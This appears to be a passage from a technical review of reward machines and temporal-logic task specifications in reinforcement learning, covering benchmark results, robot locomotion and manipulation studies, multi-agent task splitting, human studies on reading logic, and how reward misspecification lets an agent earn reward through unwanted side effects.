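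Guo and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks from *DeepLTL* and four harder ones in each environment. The table gives the average success rates:

| Method | LetterWorld, earlier tasks | LetterWorld, harder | ZoneEnv, earlier tasks | ZoneEnv, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Automaton embeddings | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
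| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

DeepLTL does worse in LetterWorld in Guo and colleagues' comparison than in the main comparison in its own paper, where it succeeded in at least 97 per cent of episodes on each of five hand-written tasks. It almost never violated a task in Guo and colleagues' tests, so most of its failures were episodes that ran out of time. They tested every agent without randomness in its actions, which might leave an agent on a small grid repeating the same loop. This may explain part of GenZ-LTL's lead in LetterWorld.

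If GenZ-LTL does not reach a subgoal within a time limit, it tries an alternative. Guo and colleagues concede that it can still report failure on a task that was possible, because solving subgoals one by one can lead to a dead end.

#### The 2026 comparison

Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, tested for such dead ends. They changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones disappear when the robot first enters a purple one. Their new method, StructLTL, gives the policy the whole sequence, as DeepLTL does, but an attention mechanism lets later subgoals adjust how the agent pursues the current one. The table gives the range of success rates over ten runs per task:

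| Method | Three tasks that require planning ahead | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.28–0.35 | 0.18–0.91 |
| DeepLTL | 0.78–0.89 | 0.85–0.96 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.49–0.65 | 0.92–1.00 |
| StructLTL | 0.92–0.94 | 0.93–0.99 |

This overturns the 2025 finding that working on one subgoal at a time works better, at least for environments where an early choice can block a later subgoal. GenZ-LTL is as good as StructLTL on the other five tasks and usually finishes them in fewer steps. Jackermeier and colleagues built the disappearing zones to expose this weakness, so the results don't show how common such blocked subgoals are elsewhere.

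StructLTL also describes each subgoal differently from DeepLTL, which lists every label that satisfies it. If a machine moves on whenever a is true and c is false, and b and d don't matter, DeepLTL lists four labels: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. StructLTL computes the shortest equivalent formula, a ∧ ¬c, and builds its encoding from the formula's parts, so it can reuse what it learned about a and c separately.

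The difference matters in a simulated warehouse, where the agent can be in a region while carrying a crate and a vase. Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on subgoals that combined at most two propositions and tested them on six tasks that combined three. Depending on the task, StructLTL succeeded in 77 to 97 per cent of episodes, DeepLTL in 4 to 78 per cent, and a version of GenZ-LTL in 45 to 77 per cent. That version left out GenZ-LTL's simplified observations, which don't suit the warehouse.

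StructLTL outperforms DeepLTL on most of these tasks, but on one of the ten main warehouse tasks with a definite end, DeepLTL scored 88 per cent and StructLTL 80.

### New propositions

These results concern new combinations of propositions the agent already knows. An agent trained on 12 letters can visit them in an order it has never tried, but the standard version of LTL2Action cannot encode a formula with a thirteenth letter. The agents also receive correct labels throughout.

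A larger vocabulary is harder to learn, even when it is fixed. When Jackermeier and Abate raised the number of coloured regions in a flat two-dimensional world from 8 to 20 and kept the network the same size, success rates generally fell and varied more between runs. An agent that has not learned to reach one region fails every task that requires going there.

Vaezipoor and colleagues ran a small experiment with letters the agent had not seen in training. They represented each letter by a random list of three numbers and used the same list in the formula and on the map. The agent trained on 12 letters and then received two-stage avoidance tasks. Its average return was 0.67 when half the letters were new and 0.61 when all were, while an agent acting at random scored −0.37.

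The agent could do this by matching the numbers in the formula to the numbers on the map, without learning a new kind of event. But an agent that has only walked to letters doesn't know how to open a door, whatever numbers represent the proposition "the door is open". In principle, GenZ-LTL's simplified observations should also allow a new colour to be substituted, since the policy's input contains only what to reach and what to avoid. A sensor would still have to recognise the colour.

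PlatoLTL, a January 2026 method by Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, aims to generalise across symbols. Jackermeier and colleagues describe it as using propositions with parameters. For example, "at A" and "at B" could both become "at position (x, y)", so that a new place is only a new pair of numbers.

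## Have reward machines worked outside small test worlds?

Most experiments so far have used gridworlds or simple simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah. In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024) write that earlier applications "did not go beyond toy domains", apart from pick-and-place tasks with a simulated robot arm. They trained their policies in simulation and then ran them on a real four-legged robot.

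### A robot arm with a camera

The arm tasks come from Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*. The agent sees a 320 × 160-pixel colour image taken from above. It chooses a pixel and whether to pick or place there, so it has 102,400 possible actions. The longest task is to put three blocks of different colours into their assigned bins.

Hand-written detectors report whether each block is in the gripper, on the table or in one of the three bins, which gives 15 propositions. Camacho and colleagues build the machine from demonstrations. Every combination of true propositions that occurs in a demonstration becomes a machine state, and an edge connects two states if one directly follows the other. The next state is just the current combination of true propositions, so the machine has no memory of earlier events. It gives the network a short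 summary of the image and supplies shaping rewards.

The potential of a machine state is γᵈ, where d is the number of transitions left to the goal. Stacking one block on another takes a pick and a place, so with γ = 0.7 the potentials are 0.49, 0.7 and 1. A successful pick earns 0.7 · 0.7 − 0.49 = 0, and an action that changes nothing earns 0.7 · 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147. Every correct action earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the best Q-value in every state is 0. According to the paper, keeping the values near zero makes training a large network more stable.

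The table gives the highest Q-values that two agents learned for stacking two red blocks. Both received shaping rewards, but only one received the machine state.

| Situation | Action | Optimal value | With machine state | Without machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both blocks on the table | pick | 0 | −0.021 | −0.073 |
| | place | −0.147 | −0.152 | −0.090 |
| one block in the gripper | pick | −0.21 | −0.355 | −0.150 |
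| | place | 0 | −0.061 | −0.112 |

Without the machine state, the agent's values for picking and placing are so close that it sometimes chooses the wrong action. The correct action can be determined from the image, which shows either one block or two. In an earlier paper on the same method, *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2020), the same kind of network easily learned to sort images by machine state when trained only for that. The agent without the machine state also did well when the blocks differed in size, or when the simulator changed their colour after a pick. The machine state therefore seems to help most when only a few pixels show the stage of the task.

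In the three-block task, the agent with both shaping and the machine state needed 2,000 training steps on batches of data. With shaping alone it needed 10,000, and with the machine state alone it never learned a good policy. In the stacking experiments, 800 steps took 32,000 interactions with the simulator. At that rate, 2,000 steps would take 80,000 interactions, or about nine days on a real arm at ten seconds each.

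The method also depends on the demonstrations used. In the 2020 experiments, every demonstration placed red first, then green, then blue. An agent that starts with blue reaches a combination that is missing from the demonstrations, so the graph gives no distance from there to the goal and the designer needs a separate rule.

### Later work on manipulation and driving

In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) tried to do without hand-written detectors. They inferred both the machine and its events from visual demonstrations, with no predefined propositions. They report that the inferred machine captured the structure of their manipulation tasks and that an agent using it learned an optimal policy.

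*RM-VLM*, which gets its labels from a vision-language model, reduces the effect of wrong labels by including physical constraints in the reward machine. If a robot arm has to unlock a drawer before opening it, a false report of "drawer open" cannot complete the task while the drawer is locked.

Like Prob-IRM, the method accounts for how likely an event was before the detector reported it. A language model estimates this likelihood from the reward machine and a description of the environment, so a bad estimate would distort the belief.

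Gómez Ruiz and colleagues included a highway simulator in their tests of signal temporal logic. Their system can run several reward machines at once and take a weighted sum of their rewards. A designer could use separate machines for speed and safe distance, but with a weighted sum, as with ordinary rewards, a large enough reward for speed can outweigh the penalty for driving too close.

### Gaits for a four-legged robot

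A trotting robot lifts its front-left and back-right feet together, then the other two. When all four feet are on the ground, the correct next move depends on which pair was last in the air. A reward for trotting is therefore non-Markovian, and a reward machine with two states can keep track of which pair that was.

*Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies* (DeFazio and Zhang, 2021) trained a simulated Unitree A1 robot to trot, pace and bound. Four propositions record which feet are at least 5 cm off the ground. The robot's reward is normally its forward movement Δx minus an energy penalty. When it reaches the next pose of the gait, the reward is instead 10,000 · tanh(Δx), which is zero if the robot steps in place and negative if it moves backwards.

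They compared this agent with three that had the same reward but no machine state. One saw only the current sensor readings, one saw three time steps, and one also saw the foot contacts. Over five runs of five million steps each, the agent with the machine learned fastest when trotting and bounding. In pacing, the agent that saw foot contacts did about as well, although the paper's introduction claims a substantial improvement for all gaits.

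The 2024 study covers six gaits, two of them new, using reward machines with at most five states. DeFazio and colleagues trained the policies in simulation for 100 to 150 million steps on uneven ground, with varying friction and random pushes to prepare them for a real robot. In all six gaits, agents that received the reward machine's state learned faster than three versions that did not, and the difference was clearest in gaits with longer foot sequences.

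DeFazio and colleagues then ran all six gaits on a real A1. The policy still needs the reward machine's state after training, so the robot detects its foot contacts with force sensors in its feet. Grounding is unusually easy here because each proposition has its own sensor. They compared the policy with the other agents only in simulation, so the hardware test shows that the gaits transfer to a real robot but not that the reward machine made them better.

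Without a limit, the agent would earn the most reward by changing pose as fast as possible. A speed command therefore sets a minimum number of time steps between poses, and the policy receives the number of time steps since the last change. At 50 decisions per second, a minimum of 10 time steps means at least 0.2 seconds per pose and 0.4 seconds for a full trot cycle. An operator can change the command while the robot walks.

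Researchers have continued to design gaits using logic, but without reward machines. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Bakirci and colleagues, 2026) describes gaits in signal temporal logic, with constraints that include safety bounds and synchronisation.

### Splitting a task among several agents

If one learner controls a whole team, its table of values grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) put the size at about two billion values for three agents on a 10 × 10 grid. To avoid this, they split the team's reward machine into one machine per agent and train each agent alone. The team machine reads one event at a time and gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete.

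Each agent i has a set Σᵢ of events that it can observe, and every event belongs to at least one agent's set. To get agent i's machine, the method projects the team machine onto Σᵢ:

1. Merge any two states connected by an event outside Σᵢ, because the agent cannot tell them apart.
2. If one event now leads from a merged state to two different states, merge those as well. Repeat until this no longer happens.
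3. Keep the remaining transitions. A merged state is final if it contains a final state of the team machine.

The next step is to check whether the local machines together still describe the team task. Their parallel composition is a machine whose state is the list of all the local states, and it is complete when every local machine is complete. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines the composition so that an event moves each local machine that has a transition for it and leaves the others unchanged. As printed, this definition lets an event that two agents share move only one of their machines. Neary and colleagues require agents to synchronise on shared events, so that each shared event moves the machines of all the agents that observe it or none of them.

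Two machines are bisimilar if each can match every sequence of transitions and rewards of the other. Neary and colleagues prove that if the team machine is bisimilar to the parallel composition, a sequence of events completes the team task exactly when each agent's part of the sequence completes that agent's local task. (The printed theorem adds that otherwise no local task is complete, which is too strong because an agent can finish its part before the others.) The result holds in the environment only if the labelling function can also be split into local functions that together output the same events.

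#### One agent holds a button while the other passes

Suppose agent 1 has to hold a button that switches off an alarm while agent 2 walks through a doorway. The team machine has three transitions:

- "press" leads from u₀ (alarm on) to u₁ (alarm off);
- "release" leads from u₁ back to u₀;
- "pass" leads from u₁ to the end, with a reward of 1.

Whether the split works depends on what each agent observes:

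| Agent 1 observes | Agent 2 observes | Agent 1's task ends after | Agent 2's task ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| press, release | pass | press | pass |
| press, release | press, release, pass | press | press, then pass |
| press, release, pass | press, release, pass | press, then pass | press, then pass |

In the first row, agent 2 can walk through with the alarm on, and agent 1 can press the button afterwards. Both local tasks are then complete, but the team task is not, so the bisimilarity condition fails.

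In the second row, agent 2 learns to wait for the button. But agent 1 cannot observe "pass", so its machine merges u₁ with the end state. Agent 1 therefore earns its reward and finishes its training episode as soon as it presses the button. It never practises holding the button, so it may walk away before agent 2 arrives.

In the third row, each agent has a copy of the full team machine and the two copies always change state together, so the condition holds. Agent 1 earns its reward only when agent 2 passes, and letting go returns the machine to u₀.

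Agent 1 can learn this without a partner. While it stands on the button, the training program simulates a "pass" with a fixed probability at each step. Neary and colleagues used 0.3 for such signals, which would make the average wait 3.3 steps. The real agent 2 may take much longer, but agent 1's policy depends only on its square and its machine state, so it stays on the button.

#### Results and limits for teams

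For undiscounted rewards, Neary and colleagues also bound the probability V that the team succeeds. If Vᵢ is the probability that agent i's local task is completed while all N agents act together, then

max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N).

If two agents each have Vᵢ = 0.9, the team succeeds with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. With ten such agents, the range is 0 to 0.9, which is too wide to be much use. Success rates measured while each agent trains alone cannot replace the Vᵢ, because the simulated partner always cooperates eventually.

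The experiments used a 10 × 10 gridworld with ten runs per task. In one task, two agents had to meet and then go to separate goals. Agents with projected machines learned the task more than ten times as fast as a central learner, though independent hierarchical learners did slightly better. With ten agents, only the team with projected machines succeeded. In a task with three agents and three buttons, the team with projected machines finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical learners.

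The method assumes that each agent's movements are independent of the others', which fails for two robots that can block each other in a corridor. The theorem also guarantees completion but not speed. If either of two buttons would work, agent 1 learns to use the nearer one, even if the other would save agent 2 a long detour.

A designer still has to supply the team machine unless an algorithm can construct it. Varricchione and colleagues cite a paper on this problem, *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

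### Language-model agents

None of the studies discussed here uses a reward machine to train or supervise a language-model agent, so there are no designs or success rates to compare. Other studies may have done so. In the work of Creus Castanyer and colleagues and in *RM-VLM*, language models help build the reward, but a separate policy learns from it.

Some labels might be easier to get for a software agent than for a robot with a camera. A log can record exactly whether the agent has run a test or sent a message. Judging whether the message was accurate is harder, and a detector for that could make mistakes.

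### Can results be compared across papers?

Some of the software is reusable. RLRom, which Gómez Ruiz and colleagues build on, adds two layers to a standard simulated environment. The first checks temporal-logic formulas at each step, and the second runs the reward machines and computes the reward. RLRom works with any learning algorithm in the Stable-Baselines3 library. RMLGym, the earlier system in Donnelly and colleagues' comparison, trains agents with monitors written in the Runtime Monitoring Language. Neary and colleagues have also published their code.

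But a machine written for one program may not run in another, because programs define reward machines differently. In the 2026 version of Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues assign a fixed reward to each pair of machine states. The trotting machine would not fit this format, since its bonus depends on how well the robot is walking.

Gridworld researchers share the coffee task as an example, and Parac and colleagues still use it. The robot studies have no common task. Even the two papers on quadruped gaits use different simulators, terrain and bonuses. The 2021 paper plots rewards in units of 100,000, while the axes in the 2024 paper stop at 3,000 or 4,000.

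Comparisons between agents in the same paper are more reliable, but the reported figures can still be inconsistent. Camacho and colleagues claim in their abstract that the reward machine reduced training by a factor of six, but the step counts in the text, 2,000 and 10,000, give a factor of five. The 2020 paper gives 200 and 1,500 steps for the same two methods, but doesn't make clear which task these figures are for.

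## Do named concepts make an agent easier to understand and to constrain?

The conditions in a reward machine use everyday words such as "coffee" and "decoration". McIlraith notes that the vocabulary can consist of events and properties that people can interpret. This might help people check the task before training, follow what the agent is doing, and restrict what it does. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence, because a person could understand the coffee task without knowing why the agent turned left.

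### How well do people read temporal logic?

Many papers on autonomous systems describe temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence behind such claims in papers from 2012 to 2022. They found 25 papers that made the claim, and none had tested whether anyone but its own authors could interpret the specifications.

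Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and the audience, some of whom knew the logic, did not spot it. The researchers then asked students and other researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, did the same for LTLf and for beginners. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in both studies:

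| Participants | Logic | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | LTL | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers | LTL | 15 | 28 |
| 40 students on an agents course, over two years | LTLf | 16 | 21–25 |
| 24 people from a symposium on LTLf | LTLf | 20 | 34 |
| 31 beginners, before any lecture on LTL | LTL | 48 | 66 |
| 24 beginners, after a lecture | LTL | 39 | 63 |

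The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But writing formulas was harder than reading them in every group. Although the symposium attendees included leading researchers, only 11 of the 24 described themselves as knowledgeable about LTLf.

The most common mistake in writing LTL was to leave out "always". Without it, McIlraith's household rule, G ¬(vacuum ∧ sleeping), becomes ¬(vacuum ∧ sleeping), which forbids vacuuming beside a sleeper only at the first step. Another common mistake, made by half of the 57 students, was to overlook that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. A reader who made this mistake with the coffee formula, φ₀, would think an agent could satisfy it by standing still and breaking nothing.

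LTLf adds difficulties. In ordinary LTL, "not next a" and "next not a" mean the same thing. On the last step of a finite trace, any "next" formula is false because there is no next step, so "not next a" is true and "next not a" is false. Symposium attendees wrongly answered 21 per cent of questions about whether such equivalences still hold in LTLf, compared with 7 per cent for the students.

### Can people spot a faulty specification?

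A designer checking a task has to decide whether every behaviour the specification allows is acceptable. Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults on this, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions from a grid-based capture-the-flag game, each with a specification in signal temporal logic. The blue team had to bring home a flag without meeting a red agent.

Participants chose among three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some plans that meet it lose, or no plan can meet it. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The first answer was correct for half of the specifications, so anyone who always chose it would have scored about 50 per cent.

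Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Participants familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The specifications appeared as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. People preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly among the three formats. So unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

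Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help by making people work through examples. They recruited 55 participants for a similar game in which the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". Some participants had to draw three winning routes that met the specification before they could call it valid, or one losing route before they could call it invalid. For one of these groups, a program also checked that the routes met the specification.

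| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| no drawing required | 62% | 20 min |
| drew routes, unchecked | 66% | 36 min |
| drew routes, checked by a program | 67% | 40 min |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The scores are higher than those of Siu and colleagues, but guessing would already give 50 per cent. Participants who approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn routes that met it. Even if three routes win, a fourth could still lose. One participant took a more useful approach and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught.

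Both experiments used an abstract game and a single session, and most participants had little or no background in formal methods. People might do better with more practice or in a domain they knew well. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find unusual behaviours that meet the specification and show them to the reviewer.

### Templates, diagrams and examples

People seem to cope better with property specification patterns, which are fixed templates for common requirements. In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, Czepa and Zdun (2020) found in two controlled experiments with 216 participants that these patterns were easier to understand than LTL. In another experiment, by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 215 participants wrote compliance rules more accurately when they used patterns. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study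 of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, also report that people understood commonly used patterns well, but warn that designers cannot simply assume that a pattern's intuitive meaning matches its formal one.

None of these experiments used diagrams of reward machines, which might be easier to read than formulas. The coffee machine's diagram has only six arrows, and a reader can check them one at a time. But to check whether an agent could earn the reward in an unwanted way, the reader has to follow whole paths through the diagram, including loops. Experts can miss these too. The Meta-World machine printed in *ARM-FM*, for example, has a loop that an agent could repeat to gain reward.

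Familiar names can also mislead. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and colleagues in which computer scientists read specifications in a formal language called Z. When the specifications referred to real things, the readers tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. Similarly, a reward machine state called "has coffee" records only that the agent has reached a coffee machine, but a reader might assume that the reward machine leaves this state if the agent spills the cup.

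Judging single examples is easier. In the LTLf study, Greenman and colleagues also asked whether particular traces satisfied a formula. Students got 2 to 3 per cent of these questions wrong, and symposium attendees got 8 per cent wrong. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), users label traces instead of writing LTLf. Each label rules out every formula that disagrees with it. In the paper's example, the user accepts a trace in which a pickup comes before a delivery and rejects one in which both happen in the same step.

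This approach still depends on the person's judgement. *CEDAR* learned three Minecraft rules from human corrections:

| Rule | Corrections | States in the learned automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

One of the paper's authors supplied all the corrections, so the experiment does not show how much different people would agree. A mistaken correction can also make the system learn the wrong rule. A nine-state automaton for "sleep at night" may be much harder to read than the phrase.

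### What does the machine state explain?

While the agent acts, an observer can see from the machine state which stage of the task the agent has reached, such as u₁ for "has coffee". The observer can also explain every past reward exactly.

Individual moves are harder to explain. If the agent in u₁ walks away from the office, it might be going round a decoration, exploring, or making a mistake, and the machine state is the same in all three cases. In the larger experiments, a neural network chooses the action, and the machine state is only one of its inputs.

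Some methods reveal more about an agent's decisions because those decisions have named parts. HRM chooses an option, so an observer can see, for example, that the agent is trying to fetch coffee. DeepLTL chooses a sequence of subgoals by comparing estimated values, so an observer can see which sequence it chose and which ones it rejected. In both methods, a neural network may still choose the individual moves.

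#### Splitting the reward into named parts

Reward decomposition shows what the agent expects from each action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The designer writes the reward as a sum, r = r₁ + r₂ + …, and the agent learns a separate Q-function for each part:

q_c(s, a) ← q_c(s, a) + α · [ r_c + γ · q_c(s′, a*) − q_c(s, a) ].

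Here a* is the next action with the highest total over the parts. If the best action for each part were used separately instead, the parts might describe different policies and would no longer add up to the agent's actual value.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for delivering coffee and −1 for breaking a decoration, and either event ends the episode. It has the coffee and can take a short route or a long one. On the short route, it delivers on step 4 with probability 0.8 and breaks a decoration on that step with probability 0.2. The long route is safe but takes seven steps. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

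| Route | Delivery | Decorations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.58 | −0.15 | 0.44 |
| Long | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

The parts show that the agent prefers the long route because of the decorations, even though the short one is better for delivery. But a network that mistook a shadow for a vase might produce the same numbers, so the parts do not show how the agent predicted the risk.

When values are stored in tables, the updates for all the parts add up to exactly the ordinary Q-learning update, so splitting the reward does not change what the agent learns. With neural networks, learning several values at once could help or hurt. Systems that run several reward machines together, such as Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' software, already have a natural part for each machine.

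#### Making decisions pass through concepts

A concept-bottleneck policy first predicts named concepts from the observation, such as "has coffee" or "decoration to the left", and then chooses an action using only those concepts. A person can change one concept and see whether the action changes. If the agent turns right only when "decoration to the left" is true, that concept explains the move, which the reward machine's state does not.

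Restricting a policy to named concepts can hurt its performance if the list leaves out information it needs. A policy that receives only "has coffee" and "at the office" cannot find its way through a building, because it has no information about where it is. If the concepts are scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers, the network may also encode extra information in them. For instance, it could use 0.91 for one corridor and 0.93 for another, and a person would read both as "has coffee".

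*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. These agents extract objects and their properties from a video game, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose actions from these relations. The paper describes their performance as competitive with that of ordinary deep agents.

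In Pong, the concepts revealed that an agent was relying on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The two usually move together, so the score did not expose the problem. The researchers could correct it by removing the opponent from the agent's concepts. A reward machine for Pong would probably not have revealed the problem, because hitting the ball and scoring a point produce the same events whichever object the agent watches.

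### Symbols as a shared language

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) make a broader case for named concepts in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm for Explainable and Advisable AI Systems*. They accept that an agent may compute internally in a form that people cannot read, but argue that it should also have a layer of symbols that people understand, for explanations and advice. A person could then tell a robot to avoid decorations instead of marking thousands of pixels or demonstrating every route.

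This argument does not require the network to be readable, so its conditions are easier to meet than those of a concept bottleneck. But a symbol may not match what the person who wrote the task meant by it. A system that learns its symbols from rewards may swap the ones for coffee and mail. Even a correctly trained detector might apply "at the office" as soon as the robot reaches the doorway, when the person meant the desk.

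Such differences can go unnoticed for a long time. If the robot always continues from the doorway to the desk, both meanings predict the same deliveries. The difference becomes visible when the person gives a new instruction, such as "wait at the office", and the robot blocks the door. Checking the symbols on ordinary episodes would miss this, so the check also needs examples near the boundary of each concept.

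### Rules from a separate authority

A restraining bolt, named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, is a set of rules that someone adds to an agent from outside. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), the authority that imposes the rules has its own sensors and propositions, separate from the agent's observations. It writes each rule in temporal logic and attaches a reward to it. A translator turns each rule into an automaton. The agent receives each automaton's state as an extra input, and the authority's rewards in addition to its own.

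For example, a building manager could install a camera that detects broken decorations. The delivery robot only has to learn that entering certain squares reduces its reward, so it doesn't need a proposition for "decoration". If a rule depends on the past, such as "after one warning, stay out of the corridor", the robot can read from the automaton's state whether it has already had the warning.

As with a reward machine, tabular Q-learning converges to the policy with the highest total reward if the robot's observations and the automaton's state together determine the probabilities of what happens next, because the combined problem is then an ordinary MDP. The condition fails if, for example, somebody moves the decorations every night and the robot has no sensor that can detect them. The authority's camera would record each breakage, but the robot could not predict the next one.

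Obedience is only encouraged. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering coffee and the bolt subtracts r for a broken decoration without ending the episode. A short route takes three steps and breaks a decoration on the second. A long route takes nine steps and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking one on the eighth. With γ = 0.9, the expected returns are:

- 0.81 − 0.9r for the short route;
- 0.43 − 0.024r for the long route;
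- 0 for staying put.

The robot takes the short route and breaks the decoration if the penalty r is below 0.43, and it stays put and delivers nothing if r is above 18. It takes the long route only when r is between these limits. If the robot's designer raises the delivery reward to 10, both limits rise tenfold, so the authority has to know the robot's reward for its own task. The robot may also break decorations during training, because it has to find out which squares carry the penalty.

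A stricter system could block forbidden actions instead of penalising them. This would require predicting which actions might break a rule, and a reward machine does not contain that information. *CEDAR* comes closer because its automaton controls the agent directly. GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint during training, but its neural network can still make mistakes afterwards. Any of these rules can also fail if the event detectors are wrong.

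### The plant that nobody named

Suppose an agent in the coffee task has the coffee, and a potted plant stands on the shortest way to the office. The vocabulary has no proposition for plants, so a square with a plant gives the same label as an empty one. With γ = 0.9, the agent has these choices:

| Route | Steps to the office | Events after the coffee | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| through the plant | 4 | office | 0.73 |
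| around the plant | 6 | office | 0.59 |
| through a decoration | never arrives | decoration | 0 |

The agent has learned to avoid breaking decorations, but it earns more reward by knocking over the plant. More training would only make this behaviour more reliable. Better detectors would not help either, because the existing ones already work correctly.

Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines do not in general solve the problem of faulty rewards, such as when a designer forgets to penalise an unwanted change or an agent finds unintended ways to earn reward.

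The designer can add "plant" to the vocabulary, but the next office may contain a sleeping cat, which the vocabulary doesn't name. A broader proposition such as "something is damaged" covers more cases, but somebody has to build a detector that recognises damage to any object.

The designer could also penalise change in general. The full definition of a reward machine allows this, because its reward function can depend on the environment state as well as on the propositions. Suppose the agent loses 0.3 for every object it disturbs and would hit the plant on its second step. The return for the route through the plant falls to 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so the agent goes round it. The designer doesn't have to name the plant, but the environment state has to record its condition. The penalty would also apply to harmless changes, such as opening a door, unless the designer listed them as exceptions.

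Toro Icarte and colleagues also cite a 2017 proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to treat a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than a complete statement of it. An agent built this way would not conclude that plants are worthless just because the reward machine omits them. It might take the longer route or ask.

Reviewers may find omissions even harder to spot than wrong conditions, since the text contains nothing about plants for them to question. Labelling example traces has the same weakness. A person who sees only "coffee, office" would approve the delivery, even though a recording of the whole episode would show the plant lying on the floor. *CEDAR* lets people annotate whole trajectories as well as sequences of symbols, but an automaton without a symbol for plants could not represent a correction about the plant.
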